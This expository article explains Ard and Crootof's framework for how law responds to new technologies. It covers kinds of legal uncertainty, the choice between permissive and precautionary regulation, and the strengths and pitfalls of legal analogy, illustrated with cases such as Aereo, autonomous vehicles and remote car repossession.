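# BJ Ard and Rebecca Crootof on How Law Should Respond to New Technologies

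## Who Ard and Crootof are and what method they propose

Technology law is the study of how legal rules affect the technologies people build and use, and how those technologies unsettle the rules. Scholars usually work on one technology at a time, such as drones, cryptocurrency or chatbots, or on one branch of law, such as privacy or copyright. BJ Ard and Rebecca Crootof, law professors in the United States, think this approach wastes effort because each invention raises the same few doubts about the law. They propose a general method for sorting those doubts and choosing a response.

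Ard is an associate dean at the University of Wisconsin Law School and writes on copyright and innovation. Crootof, of the University of Richmond, has written on new weapons and on consumer devices that stay connected to their makers. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof 2019) proposed wider civil liability for companies that remotely disable a car, an alarm or a medical implant.

Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) lays out their method in some seventy pages of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. They returned to it in a handbook chapter, Ard and Crootof's *Legal responses to techlaw uncertainties* (2024), and a coursebook, Ard and Crootof's *Technology Law* (2026), which is free to read online. They vary the order of their names because, they say, nobody could work out who contributed more. Crootof explained in the University of Richmond's *A new framework for understanding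 technology law* (2026) that they had found no coursebook treating the subject as a field of its own. Theirs applies the method to railroads, smartphones and teleporters.

Ard and Crootof call their field "techlaw" and define it as the study of how law and technology shape each other's evolution. They define technology as any mix of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends what people can do.

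### Three kinds of doubt about a speed limit

Crootof and Ard introduce their scheme with the question of whether a highway speed limit, which lawmakers wrote for cars with human drivers, applies to an autonomous vehicle.

That is an application uncertainty, a doubt about whether and how existing law applies. Lawyers mostly resolve it by reading the words of the rule, though a court may refuse a reading that leads to absurd results. Sometimes there is a gap, where perhaps no law applies. For instance, US federal gun control mainly regulates sales and transfers, which leaves out people who print a gun at home for their own use. In other cases there is an overlap, where several laws plausibly apply and may conflict.

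The same invention can be seen as a gap in the law or as an overlap between existing laws. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which a world has one set of laws for houses and another for boats, and somebody invents the houseboat. Describing the houseboat as an overlap favors having judges clarify the old rules, while describing it as a gap favors making new ones. People with a stake in the answer choose the description that supports the outcome they want.

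Even if the speed limit applies to autonomous cars, it may be unclear whether it still does any good. This is a normative uncertainty, a doubt about whether the law, as it applies, achieves what it should. If lawmakers set the limit because people react too slowly at high speed, it may be pointless for a machine that reacts faster. The rule would then be overinclusive, meaning that it restricts more than its purpose requires. But if they set it to save fuel or cut pollution, it makes as much sense for an autonomous car as for any other. Whether the limit still makes sense therefore depends on the history of the rule, and on whose account of that history one accepts.

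An interpretation can apply a legal rule soundly and still produce a bad result. Crootof and Ard give the example of a group of experts who had to decide whether a military operation against civilian data counts as an attack on a civilian "object". The experts concluded that it does not, because data is neither visible nor tangible. On their reading, the law of war forbids destroying a bank branch but not destroying the bank's records.

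Autonomous cars also raise what Ard and Crootof call institutional uncertainty, which is doubt about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to settle these questions. A court can extend the speed limit to autonomous cars but has no general power to make law. A legislature has that power but lacks an agency's expertise. Even the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is expert in road safety, may not be expert in robotics.

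Keeping these doubts apart helps people avoid talking past each other. Otherwise, one person asks whether Uber drivers are employees under the law as written, another asks whether treating them as employees leads to fair results, and each thinks the other is dodging the question. The separation also makes it harder for a judge to pass off a view about what the law should do as a neutral reading of what it says. Crootof and Ard admit that the line is blurrier in practice than their scheme suggests. US courts, for example, have more freedom to consider outcomes when they apply judge-made law than when they apply a statute, so the two questions partly merge for them. Settling one doubt can also open another, as when a court reads a rule broadly to close every gap and ends up restricting harmless conduct.

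### The order of work

The method has three steps.

1. Identify the uncertainty, or more often the several uncertainties, that the technology or its use has raised.
2. Choose an approach. A permissive one presumes against new regulation until somebody identifies harms that are likely and serious enough. A precautionary one presumes in favor of early restriction, by a ban, a moratorium or a duty to show safety first.
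3. Choose a response: stretch existing law, usually by analogy; write new law, deciding how closely to tie it to a particular technology; or reassess the whole legal regime.

Lawyers already know all three responses. Ard and Crootof put more weight on the middle step, the choice between a permissive and a precautionary approach, which they think most people make without noticing. That choice determines whether the people who profit from a technology or the people it harms have to campaign for a change in the law. It doesn't determine which response to use. Congress wrote new law in order to be permissive when it limited the liability of online services for what their users post. A military adviser who reads an old ban on indiscriminate weapons to cover some autonomous ones is being precautionary with existing law.

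Reassessing a whole legal regime is rare. One of Ard and Crootof's examples is the right to privacy, which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis derived from older law in 1890, when portable cameras had begun to threaten privacy. Courts and legislatures later adopted the right.

Crootof and Ard call their sequence "an idealized account". Few people in a legal system have every option open to them. An advocate or a scholar can work through all the steps, but judges usually have to rely on analogy, and only designated lawmakers can write new rules or set up new institutions.

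### Why they do not ask what is exceptional

Much writing on law and technology begins by asking whether a given technology is "exceptional", meaning that something about it or its use calls for new law. In 2015 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known argument of this kind, which held that robotics is exceptional and that lawyers should apply to it what they had learned from the internet. Calo had proposed a federal robotics commission a year earlier. Crootof and Ard say that Calo's willingness to carry lessons from one technology to another inspired them, but they would do this for all technologies, while Calo reserved it for exceptional ones.

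Ard and Crootof argue that how much legal confusion a technology causes depends on the society and legal system around it as much as on its design, so studying the device alone will not explain the confusion. Old technologies also raise new legal doubts when people start using them differently. And a scholar who studies only the hard cases will not learn what makes the others easy. In *Technology Law* they ask whether the latest Honda Civic must obey the speed limits that governed last year's model. It must, but the answer is obvious only because safety standards, traffic enforcement and accident law are already in place.

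The habit of asking whether a technology is exceptional also does damage when someone decides it isn't and stops thinking. Ard and Crootof's example is *Maryland v. King* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court dismissed worries about taking DNA by mouth swab because it saw the swab as the modern equivalent of fingerprinting.

Without Calo's test, a legislature short of time loses a tool it could use to decide where to look first. Ard and Crootof leave that choice to the user of their method, whom they invite to consider which uncertainties are worth exploring. The two camps may be moving closer together, as Calo has since published a method too. Wu (2026), in a book review, lists its four steps as definition, envisioning, analysis and intervention.

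Others take the opposite view, that general law is enough and technology law should not exist as a subject. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, gave this view its lasting form at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace. He recalled a dean of the University of Chicago's law school who was proud that the school offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases concern people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but Easterbrook argued that a student who read every one would still not understand contracts or torts. The student would do better to learn the general rules, with a few horse cases as examples. Easterbrook added that lawyers' beliefs about computers are probably false and their predictions worthless, so tailoring law to computers is futile.

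Lawrence Lessig, a leading scholar of internet law, replied in 1999 that studying cyberspace does teach a general lesson, which is that design regulates behavior alongside law. For example, nobody needs a law against stealing skyscrapers, because the way they are built already prevents it.

Ard and Crootof agree with Easterbrook that nobody needs a new "law of X" after every furor, and with Lessig that a single technology can show how law as a whole works. But they say both men overlooked the middle ground of studying how technologies in general interact with law in general. The traditional legal subjects also isolate lawyers from one another. A criminal lawyer works on sentencing algorithms, a patent lawyer on AI inventions, and a military lawyer on autonomous weapons, each starting from scratch.

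This is a good answer to the complaint about shallow collections of cases. It is a weaker answer to Easterbrook's other complaint, because lawyers who misjudge technology will also misjudge it under a general method. In their coursebook, Ard and Crootof respond by granting that nobody can predict all the social effects of a technology and aiming only for an answer that works for now and that somebody will have to revisit. They call this "re-solving" a question.

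### Can law keep up?

They are equally critical of the claim that law cannot keep up with technology, which scholars call the pacing problem and associate mainly with the law professor Gary Marchant. Existing law applies to every invention from the start. Whoever builds the first "thingamabob" must follow commercial law to sell it and must pay damages after hitting somebody with it. They say most existing law fits most new technologies most of the time, and people notice only the failures because those make the news.

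Law also affects which technologies companies find worth building, well before anyone complains that the law has fallen behind. The saying that law lags behind technology has a political use too, since people who believe a technology is inevitable have an excuse to do nothing about it.

Crootof and Ard concede that law lags behind some technologies, but they call such lags the exception. They support this claim with examples and don't count cases. It is easy to conclude that law keeps up with most new technologies if they include next year's Honda Civic, but Marchant wasn't worried about products like that. Crootof and Ard's stronger point is that lag is not inevitable, because legal actors can intervene deliberately, though often only for a short time before designs and habits become hard to change.

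### A car that repossesses itself

Crootof (2024) applies the method to car repossession in *Remote Repossession*, which considers what should change when a lender no longer has to send a person to take the car. A Ford patent application from February 2023 described an internet-connected car that could respond to missed payments by driving itself to a public place, the repossession agency or even a junkyard. US law ordinarily lets a lender take back a car without going to court, provided that nobody "breaches the peace" in the process. *Slavery, Self-Help, and Secured Transactions* (2025) traces the history of that power.

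Crootof started where most legal scholars would, with the purpose of the existing law, which is to protect public safety. Self-driving repossession partly serves that purpose because it reduces the dangers of repossessing a car in person. But the departing car might injure its owner or damage property, and it might hit a third party without anyone being obviously responsible. Knowledge of other technologies already helped Crootof here, because she knew that when machines are involved, blame tends to shift from whoever could best have avoided an accident to whoever was closest to it.

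Crootof writes in *Technology Law* that the usual analysis would have ended there, with advice to judges on how to read the law when injured people sue. Looking for further uncertainties revealed interests that have little to do with safety. When repossession required a human visit, borrowers had some protection that no statute spelled out: a measure of due process, a person to deal with, and freedom from harm that a company inflicts at a distance. Crootof calls these "structural rights". They depended on the need for a visit, which the new technology removes.

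Choosing between a permissive and a precautionary approach then changed the recommendation. Courts hear one dispute at a time and are poorly placed to consider all the rights at stake, so Crootof concluded that the law should codify those rights in advance. Ford stopped answering the patent office and let the application lapse in October 2023, as The Record reported in *Ford drops attempt to patent tech allowing lenders to remotely meddle with cars*.

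The case bears on an early objection by the law professor Michael Madison. In the Jotwell review *No Machines in the Garden*, Madison (2021) admired Crootof and Ard's article, in which they thank Madison for comments, and compared it to a field guide. But Madison thought it "best viewed as a tool for understanding" and not really a working method for reaching a judgment in a particular case. Crootof and Ard had included examples throughout but had not applied the whole framework to any single problem, real or imaginary.

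*Remote Repossession* fills much of that gap. The extra steps moved Crootof from advising judges to calling for codified rights, a different conclusion for a different audience. But the steps did not supply the weights. Someone still had to decide that dealing with a human being before losing a car is worth protecting, and worth more than avoiding a confrontation in the driveway. An analyst who cared mostly about avoiding those confrontations could follow the same steps and recommend waiting, especially once Ford had dropped the idea. Crootof also concedes that someone who had never heard of the method could have reached the same conclusions, and a trial by one of its inventors is weak evidence of how well it would work for anyone else. The framework is therefore about what Madison said it was as a procedure for deciding cases, but it did better as a checklist, because it led Crootof past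 the point where the usual analysis stops.

Madison also had a reservation about the emphasis on uncertainty itself. Some scholars hold that room to argue over what a law means is essential to the rule of law, and that certain technologies threaten to remove it. They do not see doubt about the speed limit as simply a defect to fix. Crootof and Ard partly agree, allowing that a gap in the law can be useful because it leaves space for innovation or makes an interpreter think harder than a clear rule would.

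## Whether to wait or to restrict a technology first

A lawmaker who leaves a gap in the law to give inventors room has already taken the permissive approach, perhaps without noticing. Crootof and Ard think most lawmakers start there because too many new products appear for anyone to examine each one before it goes on sale. They treat the permissive and precautionary approaches as two ends of a spectrum. The same person may take different positions on different technologies, and be relaxed about autonomous cars but terrified of autonomous weapons, or the reverse.

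### The case for waiting

The benefits of a new technology are as hard to foresee as its risks, and an early rule may stop people from discovering those benefits. Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation", argues that most ethical problems become apparent only once people use a technology. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* summarizes his point that rules written for hypothetical worst cases keep useful inventions from appearing, a loss nobody sees.

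Existing law still applies to a technology while lawmakers wait to regulate it. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, note that group lawsuits can cost a firm billions. They add that buyers also do some regulating by avoiding products that look unsafe or intrusive. This works only if buyers have alternatives. Someone who joins the one social network that all their friends use doesn't necessarily approve of how it handles personal data.

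Lawmakers who act early can also waste their effort. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, international lawyers expected that states would soon be able to control the weather, and some proposed entire new legal regimes for it. Crootof and Ard say that the technology never arrived and that building the regimes would have wasted political capital. The history is a little more complicated, because the United States had already seeded clouds over Vietnam, and in 1977 states began signing a treaty against hostile weather modification. But banning one use is a much smaller commitment than the proposed regimes, so the example still shows how acting early can waste effort.

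### The case for restricting early

Some harms are permanent, and others take decades to show. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons for about forty years before scientists worked out in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

Designs also become harder to change over time. Nobody set cybersecurity rules for early internet-connected products. Crootof and Ard say this led to home appliances, voting machines and satellites that are open to hacking and that neither households nor governments want to pay to overhaul.

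David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated this problem in its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a young technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars often repeat the point by complaining that law comes "too early or too late". UTS (2026), a post from the University of Technology Sydney, accepts this complaint but calls it incomplete because it leaves out what law already does while people develop a technology.

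An early restriction can ease Collingridge's dilemma. Crootof and Ard argue that regulators can also make developers supply information about a technology while its design is still easy to change, whereas advocates of waiting tend to assume that regulators learn only by letting people use it. In US drug approval, for example, a company has to test a new drug in laboratories, on animals and then on people, and show that it is safe and effective, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will allow it to be sold.

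Regulators have imperfect information when they judge a drug. Larouche and Yu point out that nobody has yet used it in ordinary life, that most of the facts come from the company, and that the trial groups may not resemble the eventual patients. An estimate from about 25 years ago put deaths from adverse drug reactions in the European Union, which has a similar system, at 197,000 a year. A duty to run trials also produces more information than most restrictions do. A plain ban keeps a design from becoming hard to change, but regulators learn much less from it because nobody is using the technology.

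### The precautionary principle and cost-benefit analysis

Arguments for early restriction usually appeal to the precautionary principle. *General Background*, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, traces the principle to international environmental initiatives of the 1970s and German policy of the 1980s. People use the name for different rules. Under the weakest, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The strongest would ban a technology until someone has firmly established that it is safe. A procedural version keeps restrictions in place until the technology's proponents justify lifting them.

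The law professor Cass Sunstein has a well-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle. He argues that restricting a technology carries risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids both the technology and the restriction, and gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Crootof and Ard avoid the dispute over definitions by treating precaution as a stance that a lawmaker can adopt for one technology and drop for the next. His objection doesn't apply to them, since they never claim that precaution is always right, but their approach doesn't tell a lawmaker which dangers to count.

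Sunstein and the economist Robert Hahn prefer cost-benefit analysis, which seems to avoid starting with a presumption. Crootof and Ard reply in a footnote that the analysis takes time, and that somebody must decide whether to allow the technology in the meantime. A government that does nothing until the analysis is finished has chosen the permissive approach. Their reply leaves open whether cost-benefit analysis is a good way to make the final decision, and a regulator could also use a quick, rough estimate of costs and benefits to decide what to do until then.

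### Who has to campaign for a change

Since the first decision may be wrong, Crootof and Ard consider how likely anyone is to correct it. They borrow from public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics.

1. The starting presumption decides who has to ask for a change: the people whom a technology harms, or the people who want to sell or use it.
2. Suppose a regulator wrongly restricts a safe product. Its maker is losing money and has good reason to gather evidence and lobby.
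3. Suppose instead that a regulator wrongly allows a harmful product. The harm may fall on millions of people, each with too little at stake to organize, while the firms that profit have every reason to resist.
4. Excessive caution is therefore more likely to provoke a correction than excessive permissiveness.

Leaded gasoline fits this argument closely. Scientists recognized its risk to public health as early as the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years, partly by obscuring data on how much harm it did. The October 2025 draft of *Technology Law* adds access to information to the factors that determine whether a group can mobilize, alongside its size, concentration and political power. The lead campaign suggests why access to information matters, since people won't organize against a harm they don't know about.

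A group's power can matter more than its size in getting a legislature to act. Crootof and Ard contrast defendants who must wear GPS ankle monitors, who have little hope of influencing one, with politicians, who had reason to fear deepfakes, or artificially generated video. About a year after deepfakes came to public attention, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to warn the congressional intelligence committees when foreign actors aimed deepfakes at US elections.

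This example is weaker evidence than the lead case because the law only required a warning and restricted nobody. The experience of less powerful victims is stronger evidence. People used deepfakes from the start to put women's faces into pornography, but Congress did not make it a federal crime to publish such images without consent until 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act.

### People whom delay harms

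The argument depends on someone fighting for a technology that has been wrongly restricted. Crootof and Ard acknowledge that precaution neglects the risk of going without a technology, and they give two examples. Irradiating food kills bacteria, so the FDA's caution about it may have led to deaths from infections. Longer testing of a cancer treatment may catch lethal side effects, but some patients who would have benefited die in the meantime.

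Cancer patients can organize more easily than people with food poisoning. They know who they are, have doctors and charities to speak for them, and often want the same thing as the drug's maker. People with food poisoning will probably never learn that irradiation could have prevented it. They are as scattered as those who breathed leaded exhaust, and have to rely on firms that hope to sell irradiated food. Companies may therefore correct excessive caution fairly well for a patented drug, but badly for something useful that would earn nobody much money. Crootof and Ard allow for this when they write that correction will depend on how concentrated and powerful the people harmed by inaction are. They also grant that changing the rule later does little for anyone already harmed.

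Economists have made a similar objection to drug approval since 1973, when Sam Peltzman argued that its costs and delays could lead to more deaths. Larouche and Yu respond that someone always has to pay to find out whether a drug does good or harm, and that approval only moves that cost to before the drug is sold. This answers the objection about cost better than the one about delay, since approval doesn't help a patient who dies waiting for the drug.

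Regulators in the United States and Europe have set up faster routes for promising drugs, which shorten the wait but raise the risk of approving a drug that should have been rejected. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that European and Japanese regulators declined to approve. Few doctors prescribed it, and its maker abandoned it in 2024.

### How to choose

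Crootof and Ard give two tests for choosing between the permissive and precautionary approaches. The first is how serious the risk is. Serious or irreversible threats justify precaution, while the permissive approach suits technologies that seem unthreatening or likely to lead to further inventions. The second is who would suffer if the technology spread, or if the law held it back, and whether those people could get a bad decision changed.

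Judging how serious a risk is takes knowledge that people lack early on. Crootof and Ard partly avoid this problem by letting lawmakers reason from categories. A legislature can be precautionary about a class of technology, such as new medical treatments, or about an industry that has caused harm before, such as banking. Privacy advocates argue this way about new surveillance tools, citing how people have used similar ones. When the risk itself is unclear, it is more useful to ask who could mobilize to undo a mistake, because this gives a lawmaker a reason to favor the side that would find it harder.

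Either approach can rely on existing law or new law. Congress passed new laws to take a permissive approach to online services. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields them from most liability for what their users post. A 1998 copyright law protects services that host infringing material if they meet certain conditions, such as removing the material when the copyright owner complains.

Crootof and Ard say these laws paved the way for today's internet. But the laws fit awkwardly with the case for waiting, which relies on ordinary law to deal with harms as they appear. Larouche and Yu observe that the threat of liability normally makes inventors careful, and that online immunity removed much of that pressure. So besides waiting, Congress disabled part of the law that makes waiting safe.

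### Whether two approaches are enough

The contrast between waiting and restricting can oversimplify what government does. Agencies license small trials, demand reports, fund research and set standards, and they adjust these measures as they learn. Even the FDA, the usual example of precaution, keeps monitoring drugs after it approves them. Calo (2026), in *Law and Technology*, argues that law has the broader job of channeling technology toward human flourishing, and counts inaction among law's failures. The United States, for example, went three decades without a plan for nuclear waste and still has no comprehensive privacy law.

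Crootof and Ard can accept most of this, because a spectrum can include mixed approaches. Their question about the starting presumption still matters, because even a regulator with twenty tools has to decide whether a company may sell its product while the regulator chooses among them.

Larouche and Yu disagree that the two approaches should be mixed. They argue that any one invention should fall under either the precautionary approach, which they call "protective", or the permissive one. Over time, they say, each approach becomes part of how people in an industry think. Drug developers learn to assess harm early, while digital firms learn to "move fast and break things".

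Ard and Crootof see two ways this arrangement can fail. One is "risk creep", in which a series of apparently harmless products leads to a dangerous one. They think this happened with social networks in the 2010s, when the permissive approach was already too entrenched to drop easily. The other is that digital firms move into sectors with stricter rules and those rules weaken. Telecommunications regulators almost completely abandoned their protective approach after computer networks arrived, and broadcasting regulators kept theirs only for traditional broadcasters.

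Larouche and Yu conclude that neither approach suits AI and look instead to "responsible innovation". According to the Mercatus Center, its supporters want governments, academics and advocacy groups to help set the standards for developing and using a technology. Larouche and Yu think the European Union's AI Act seems to follow this third approach. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves many others largely alone. One could equally describe this as precaution for some uses and permission for the rest. On that reading, AI calls for a finer division of cases but not necessarily a third approach.

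## How far existing law can be stretched by analogy

Lawmakers usually try existing rules first, whether they wait or restrict a technology early. Crootof and Ard say that legal actors overwhelmingly prefer stretching existing law to writing new law. Stretching existing law takes little effort, suits people who already know the old categories, and lets them apply a rule without agreeing on its ultimate purpose.

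Lawyers stretch a rule by analogy, arguing that a new thing is enough like an old thing for the same law to govern both. People who want new law need analogies too, because they have to show that the available comparisons fail.

### Three jobs at once

An analogy can help people understand something unfamiliar, link it to a precedent, and favor the outcome the speaker wants. Crootof and Ard think lawyers often fail to distinguish between these three uses.

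Ard and Crootof use the names for autonomous cars as an example. "Driverless car" compares the machine with an ordinary car and points out what is missing. After a crash, the name also suggests that the person who would normally be responsible wasn't there. "Self-driving car" suggests that the car acted, which draws attention away from the companies that designed, built and sold it. "Driverless car" also makes people picture a private car, though such vehicles might become part of a centrally run transport network. "Horseless carriage" similarly left out that automobiles generally needed paved roads, which gave governments new ways to direct and watch traffic.

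A lot can depend on whether two things are judged alike. International trade rules require similar treatment for "like products", so countries argue over which products are alike. In 1950 a trade panel found that two kinds of fertilizer were not.

### Television through a rented antenna

The US Supreme Court case *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) involved three competing analogies. For a monthly fee, Aereo let people watch broadcast television over the internet. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a program, Aereo assigned that person an antenna, saved a personal copy of the broadcast and began streaming it a few seconds later. Subscribers watching the same program each had a separate antenna and copy.

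Copyright owners have the exclusive right to perform their works publicly. The Court had to decide whether Aereo was performing the programs or only supplying equipment that its subscribers used to perform them.

Aereo compared its service to a home antenna and a digital video recorder, which operate only at the viewer's direction. On this view, the subscribers performed the programs, so Aereo did not infringe copyright.

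Six justices compared Aereo to cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies did not perform programs because they only gave viewers a better antenna. Aereo's argument was close to this. Congress rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976 largely to reverse those decisions. It brought cable systems under the Act and let them retransmit broadcasts if they paid a set fee. The majority concluded that Congress would have wanted the same protection against Aereo. Aereo's separate antennas and copies were a real technical difference, but one that did not matter to subscribers or broadcasters.

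Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with two other justices, compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. A copy shop is not directly liable for what customers copy on its machines, because they choose the material. Scalia thought Aereo's subscribers chose the programs in the same way, and he called the majority's reasoning "guilt by resemblance".

Crootof and Ard say Scalia's comparison suggested that the industry was not responsible for its users' infringement. But Scalia said Aereo might still be secondarily liable, meaning responsible for encouraging or profiting from infringement by others, and he would have left that question to the lower courts. The company's comparison and Scalia's therefore led to the same answer to the question before the Court, but Scalia's left Aereo at greater risk of liability.

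After the Supreme Court held that Aereo infringed copyright because it resembled a cable system, Aereo asked for the license that the 1976 Copyright Act gives cable systems. The Copyright Office replied that internet services did not qualify, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy later that year.

### Which traits matter

The justices agreed on how Aereo's equipment worked but disagreed about which facts mattered. Crootof and Ard call a trait that matters to a particular legal question a "legally salient characteristic". They take the idea from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. His *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) responded to Calo's proposal that lawyers start by identifying a technology's "essential qualities". Balkin argued that a technology's effects come less from the thing itself than from the social relations in which people use it. He advised lawyers to ask what a technology makes important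 and to worry less about what is new. The novelty of Uber's app, for instance, distracted people from the fact that Uber sells rides, which many existing rules cover.

To apply the test, a lawyer first settles what the legal question is and what the rule is for, then asks which of the technology's traits matter to that question. These may be design features, what the technology lets people do, who uses it, or who gains power from it.

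An automobile can be like a wagon for one rule and unlike it for another. Both have four wheels, which could matter a great deal under a law on axle standards but is irrelevant to a speed limit. An autonomous truck might count as a "vehicle" under traffic law and as a "servant" when a court decides whether its owner must pay for an accident. The imaginary teleporter in *Technology Law* also calls for several comparisons. Lawmakers could learn about controlling disease from sixteenth-century shipping, and about regulating something that bypasses the point of sale from 3D printers.

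People can follow the test and still disagree, because they may read the rule's purpose differently. For example, one federal law let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into areas where it was banned. The law could also cover automobiles if its purpose was to punish carrying the liquor, but not if the word "wagon" was meant strictly. A federal court in Montana took the strict view in 1916, and Congress added automobiles to the law the next year.

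### "Which analogy?" and "is there an analogy?"

As with the houseboat, how someone asks the question can largely determine the answer. Someone who asks which analogy fits has assumed that one of the old rules applies. If they ask whether any analogy fits, new law will seem necessary once they find the flaws that every comparison has. Crootof and Ard want people to admit which question they have chosen.

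Consider gig workers, such as drivers who find passengers through an app. Labor advocates compare them to employees, while the companies compare them to independent contractors. Both sides assume that one of the existing categories fits. One could argue instead that neither was designed for people who choose their own hours but work under an app's control, and that these workers need a new category.

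Uber, Lyft and other companies first relied on existing law to treat their drivers as contractors. When California's courts and legislature moved toward treating drivers as employees, new law became the better way to protect contractor status, so the companies paid for a 2020 ballot measure that kept drivers as contractors but gave them some new benefits.

People who ask which legal category a new technology belongs to can also miss that several sets of rules may apply. For example, those who ask whether Uber is a data company or a taxi service tend to overlook that it might have to obey the rules for both.

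The right comparison for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, depends on the legal question. Crootof and Ard think these weapons are enough like others for existing weapons law to determine when an army may use them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because states must review new weapons before using them, and there is no precedent for reviewing a weapon whose abilities may emerge later.

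The weapon analogy can't settle who should answer for an accident, because an ordinary weapon does not act independently. The soldier analogy fails too, because a human soldier, unlike a machine, can be deterred by the threat of punishment. Crootof and Ard think child soldiers and animals in combat are closer matches, because they act independently but are not deterred by such threats. International criminal law doesn't hold either of them individually liable, so even the best available comparison leaves a gap in liability, which Crootof has argued new law should fill.

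Comparing the weapon to a child or an animal establishes that punishing the machine would be pointless, which few people would dispute. The need for new law depends on whether existing law can reach the commander who deployed the weapon or the company that built it, and the comparison doesn't settle that.

### How stretching goes wrong

Some rules don't work when stretched to cover a new technology. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. But a submarine has no room for them and can't safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in World War II.

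Crootof and Ard blame the rule's failure on an analogy that overlooked how submarines differ from ships. But the governments that signed these treaties had just seen submarines sink merchant ships in large numbers during a world war, and Britain had wanted to abolish submarines altogether. Some probably understood that the rule would make submarines nearly useless against trade and saw that as an advantage. The example still shows that a rule can fail when obeying it means giving up a weapon that navies are determined to use, but it is weaker evidence that the drafters misunderstood the technology.

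A stretched rule can also cover too much. US courts extended trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property from interference, to junk email sent to a company's computers. The same reasoning then threatened useful programs that collect information from websites, and even non-commercial email. Courts can correct this kind of mistake, as the California Supreme Court did in 2003 when it refused to apply the tort to a former Intel employee's mass emails to Intel staff, because the emails had not damaged or impaired the company's computers.

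Third, an analogy can create a new risk. Software researchers often publish the security flaws they find, partly because the maker can then fix them. Some AI researchers cited this practice to argue for publishing their own work openly. Drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Crootof and Ard object that the comparison leaves out how easy software is to patch. If a paper shows people how to make convincing fake videos, nobody can issue a patch that stops viewers from believing them, so publishing may help attackers more than defenders. This analogy shaped a professional norm, but a legislature could make the same mistake.

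### How an analogy becomes entrenched

A bad analogy may survive after people notice its faults. Stability is valuable, so lawyers may prefer a familiar rule to a better one. The chosen rule also affects what companies build. For example, whether regulators treat cryptocurrency as money, a security or a commodity will affect which uses of it are more profitable.

The submarine treaties are technically still in force, and Crootof and Ard say states have to make strained legal arguments to justify their conduct under them. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules but declined to base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare.

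Entrenchment can also narrow what reformers ask for. Because people thought of the internet as a place, disability advocates argued that a US law on access to "places" of public accommodation covered websites. This made many websites easier to use. It may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the internet's infrastructure, where inaccessible designs became harder to change.

Crootof and Ard think household devices that stay connected to their makers are close to this point. A company can alter or disable such a device remotely, and anyone hurt as a result may sue for negligence. The law has not settled what the company owes its customers, so a court will look for a comparison. It could plausibly compare the company to a repossession agent, a public utility or a landlord.

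Suppose a company switches off a connected heating system in January because its owner has missed a payment.

- **Repossession agent:** the company could probably act without going to court, as long as it avoided a breach of the peace. That is easy to do from a distance.
- **Public utility:** it would usually have to give notice first, and many states restrict winter shutoffs.
- **Landlord:** it would probably need a court's permission, since most states don't let landlords force tenants out on their own.

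The first courts to choose among these comparisons may influence more than their own cases. Companies will design products and write contracts around the duty those courts impose, customers will come to expect the treatment that duty requires, and later courts may take these practices and expectations as evidence of what is normal. If a court chose the repossession agent comparison because the first case involved a missed payment, later courts might apply it to a company that disabled a device for some other reason.

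### Whether courts should give up analogies

If an analogy is this subjective and this hard to undo, courts might do better without it. Whitney (2018) makes a similar argument about free speech law in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*.

Heather Whitney's main example is *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). New York residents sued Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for leaving their pro-democracy websites out of its results, allegedly at the Chinese government's request. A federal court dismissed the suit, comparing Baidu's choice of results to a newspaper editor's choice of stories, which the First Amendment protects.

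Whitney replies that organizing information may not be the reason newspapers deserve protection. A grocery store also conveys information by arranging its shelves, but few people would call it a publisher. Other comparisons lead to the opposite result. Law schools organize information when they hold job fairs, yet the Supreme Court has ruled that the government may require them to give military recruiters equal access. If a search engine is like a law school, the government could require it to list a website. Whitney concludes that courts should decide what counts as protected speech by considering the purposes of free speech, such as democratic self-government or freedom of thought.

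Crootof and Ard cite Whitney when answering people who would abandon analogies for new technologies altogether, but Whitney's proposal concerns only the reach of the First Amendment. They answer that lawyers can't extend the law without analogies and should use them more carefully. Someone who relies on an analogy should consider alternatives, explain the choice, admit where the comparison fails and check it again as the technology's uses change.

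Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave a fuller defense of analogy in a 2018 reply to Whitney for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Lakier argues that aims like democracy are so general that judges will nearly always disagree about how to apply them. Analogies, in Lakier's view, limit judges' discretion and let them agree on a result when they disagree about theory. They also make it harder for judges to deny protection to speech they dislike. Lower courts had found, for example, that lurid true-crime magazines had too little social value to be protected, but in 1948 the Supreme Court protected them because they resembled other literature.

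Lakier thinks the *Baidu* court chose the wrong analogy. She sees a search engine as more like a cable company than a newspaper, because search engines and cable companies both control people's access to speech that others have produced. The government has more room to regulate cable companies than newspapers.

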